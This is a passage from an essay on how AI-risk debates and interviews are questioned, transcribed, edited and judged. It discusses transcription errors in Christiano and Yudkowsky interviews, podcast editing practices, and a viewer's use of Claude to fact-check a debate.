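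The 2026 LessOnline event came fairly close to the procedure, because Shapira defended his claims one at a time, the third being that the outcome is lethal even if people align the first superintelligences. But the audience could use flags to end an exchange when they were bored or had heard enough, even if Shapira and the challenger hadn't resolved anything. Separating the claims also didn't make them clear, as the trouble over "soon" showed. Yudkowsky's show of hands with Irving finds disagreements faster, but Miessler's later steps are still needed to resolve them.

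### Whether any of this works

The evidence on how interviewers draw out a crux is thin. The best comes from two answers in the same interview. Christiano first talked about who should decide, then, after Patel reworded the question, about what he himself would want. The answers were only a minute or so apart, so the rewording is the most likely reason for the change. The two 2023 interviews with Yudkowsky are a weaker comparison. Patel had prepared objections and got a clear crux about verification, while the Bankless hosts were caught off guard and mostly didn't get one. But Patel also talked to Yudkowsky for four hours, and by then Yudkowsky had had more practice at explaining himself to strangers.

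It's easy to select only the cases where a questioning technique worked. Persistence failed in 2021, when Christiano asked Yudkowsky several times for a prediction that would distinguish their views and didn't get one he could bet on. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project understood each other well after restating each other's views, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that restating helped.

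An interviewer could test some of this with little effort. For example, Patel could mark ten vague answers in each interview, toss a coin to decide which ones to follow up, and then ask readers whether the guest had named a belief that would change the guest's mind if it proved false.

### Three transcripts

Most people who quote these interviews work from a transcript, and a crux can depend on a single word. The page for Patel's 2023 interview with Christiano still has a notice that the transcript is machine-generated, may contain errors, and will be replaced by a human-made one in about a week. Some of the errors are easy to spot, such as a new "species of mines" where Christiano must have said "minds".

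A more serious transcription error occurs where Christiano discusses research into whether an AI resents the people who control it. Patel had asked whether such close control was morally acceptable, and Christiano thought this kind of research was probably good. The transcript then reads, "I would guess that will on average to crease." He could have said "increase" or "decrease", and the sentence doesn't make clear what would change. His next remark, that the main effect would be to avoid building that kind of AI, suggests that he meant a decrease in something bad. An editor who changed "to crease" to "increase" would produce a sentence that reads normally but probably means the opposite of what he said, and careful readers would no longer see an error that prompts them to check the recording.

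The same transcript also attributes some of Patel's words to Christiano. Just before 5:41, "say we're in the situation" appears as Christiano's line, but it is the start of Patel's next question. The error is harmless there, but in a longer question it could make a premise that the host was only proposing look like the guest's own belief.

A volunteer spent more than eight hours correcting a machine-made transcript of the follow-up to Yudkowsky's Bankless interview. The work was hard because Yudkowsky sometimes spoke fast, the audio had gaps, and English wasn't the volunteer's first language. The result still had so many errors that a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI doubted whether it was much use, and made a corrected version. In an early Bankless transcript, Yudkowsky praises somebody for "taking a microscope to these giant inscrutable matrices", but there are question marks where the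 name should be. The missing name matters because Yudkowsky praised very few people in that interview. A reader suggested it was Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability.

For the debate between Yudkowsky and Irving, gustaf used five transcription services, merged the results with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and spent about six hours checking and editing the text by hand. The services tend to make different mistakes, so an editor can listen again wherever their transcripts disagree. The editor could still miss an unfamiliar name that all five get wrong. Checking took about four hours for each hour of talk, so at that rate the Wolfram conversation would take about 17 hours.

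This transcript is much easier to check than the other two because each speaker's turn links to the matching moment in the video. It also records gestures. When Yudkowsky said that alignment was beyond the reach of current institutions, Irving answered, "Here. Or sorry, here," which is unclear without gustaf's note that Irving was indicating high disagreement. The subheadings call for more caution, since an AI wrote them and neither speaker used them to describe his own view.

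### Asking an AI to check a debate

The anonymous man who debated Yudkowsky in spring 2026 kept telling viewers to ask their own AI assistants whether he was right. One viewer made a transcript with a speech-to-text program, gave it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and asked it, in what the viewer called an unbiased way, to check the facts and comment.

Claude was useful on small points that a viewer could check in a few minutes. It confirmed Yudkowsky's description of Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial servants wipe out humanity. It agreed with the opponent's correction about matrix multiplication but called it minor, and found no direct quotation to support his claim that the writer Nassim Taleb considers Yudkowsky an idiot.

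Claude did worse on a claim about Donald Trump. The opponent said Trump had said he would look over AI models before their release. Claude called this mostly wrong, chiefly because the orders Trump had signed didn't require such a review. But the claim was about what Trump had said, and he could have said it without signing an order. Claude had answered a claim the opponent didn't quite make, as people in these debates also do when they talk past each other.

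Claude also gave the verdict that Yudkowsky "won easily". Many people would agree, since his opponent had argued very little about AI. Even so, Claude was not an ideal judge. It approved Yudkowsky's description of Anthropic's safety tests, partly on evidence from Anthropic, its own developer. The opponent said he ran an AI laboratory, so he may have been one of Anthropic's competitors. Yudkowsky has also published far more than an anonymous opponent, so a model trained on internet text has had many more chances to learn his side of the argument. These reasons for doubt don't prove that Claude favoured him, and neither could a single answer.

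A viewer could test an AI's verdict on who won a debate by replacing the names with A and B, swapping the order in which the model reads the two cases, and trying models from several companies. If the verdict changes when only the names do, it should count for very little. A stable verdict is better but not conclusive, since the companies train their models on much of the same text. It's safer to ask an AI for specific factual errors, with sources, and decide for yourself who won. The transcript needs checking first, because the AI may mistake a transcription error for a speaker's error.

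### What listeners don't hear

An accurate transcript can still leave out part of the conversation. In 2022, 80,000 Hours let guests see the questions beforehand, and afterwards remove anything they liked or re-record answers. An engineer took out false starts and filler words. Harris then cut weaker passages and moved the most engaging part to the beginning, even if it came from the third hour. Some two-hour episodes were cut from 10 to 14 hours of recording.

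Wiblin thinks guests speak more openly when they know they can cut something later. Harris adds that guests who can't cut anything will always be too cautious, because one bad remark could be a disaster, while speaking frankly makes the interview only slightly better. This is plausible, and allowing cuts may be the only way to get some people to talk about their doubts.

But cuts can also remove the evidence. Harris gave the example of a guest saying they don't really have a good answer, which he might cut because the question didn't go anywhere. Schulman said almost exactly that when Patel asked what AI companies would be waiting for during a pause, and it was the most informative moment of that interview. Moving sections around can mislead too. If a guest gives a 30% risk in the first hour, hears a good objection and says 15% in the third, an episode that opens with the third hour makes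 the guest seem to have become more worried. Cutting a guest's hesitations makes them sound more certain than they were. The live stream of Yudkowsky and Hotz is a better record in these respects, since nobody could edit it before viewers heard it.

The choice of guests also matters. Wiblin avoids people who have to keep many others happy, and prefers to wait until they resign. Leike's case supports this approach. While running the Superalignment team, he told Wiblin he was confident he could get more computing power. After resigning, he wrote that the team had struggled to get enough. The statements were ten months apart, so he may have been sincere both times, but when he made the first he still had to work with OpenAI's management.

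Wiblin also found it hard to book people whose arguments didn't persuade him. His example was economists who are more sceptical of markets than he is, but the same difficulty could keep out people who doubt that AI is dangerous. By 2022 he had never hosted a debate, partly, he said, out of cowardice. When guests are chosen this way, even a very good collection of interviews can't show how common a view is among experts.

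### When speakers revise what they said

People misspeak, and some correct themselves within seconds, as Irving did with his raised hand. Other corrections come later and elsewhere, as when Bengio corrected von Wendt's account of his risk estimate in a comment, which anybody who read only the original post would have missed.

Hotz's revision is harder to classify. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), he moved his crux from cooperation between AIs to their design, and added that he was "totally" spitballing. He had more time to think about the later version, but Yudkowsky was no longer there to ask whether Hotz would change his mind if AIs turned out to be formal systems. The later version isn't necessarily his true crux, so it's best to quote both, with their dates.

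Readers can also miss a revision that a speaker makes later in the same recording. Patel's summary of the 2023 Christiano episode lists "40% by 2040", the figure people are most likely to quote, but omits the doubts Christiano expressed about it near the end.
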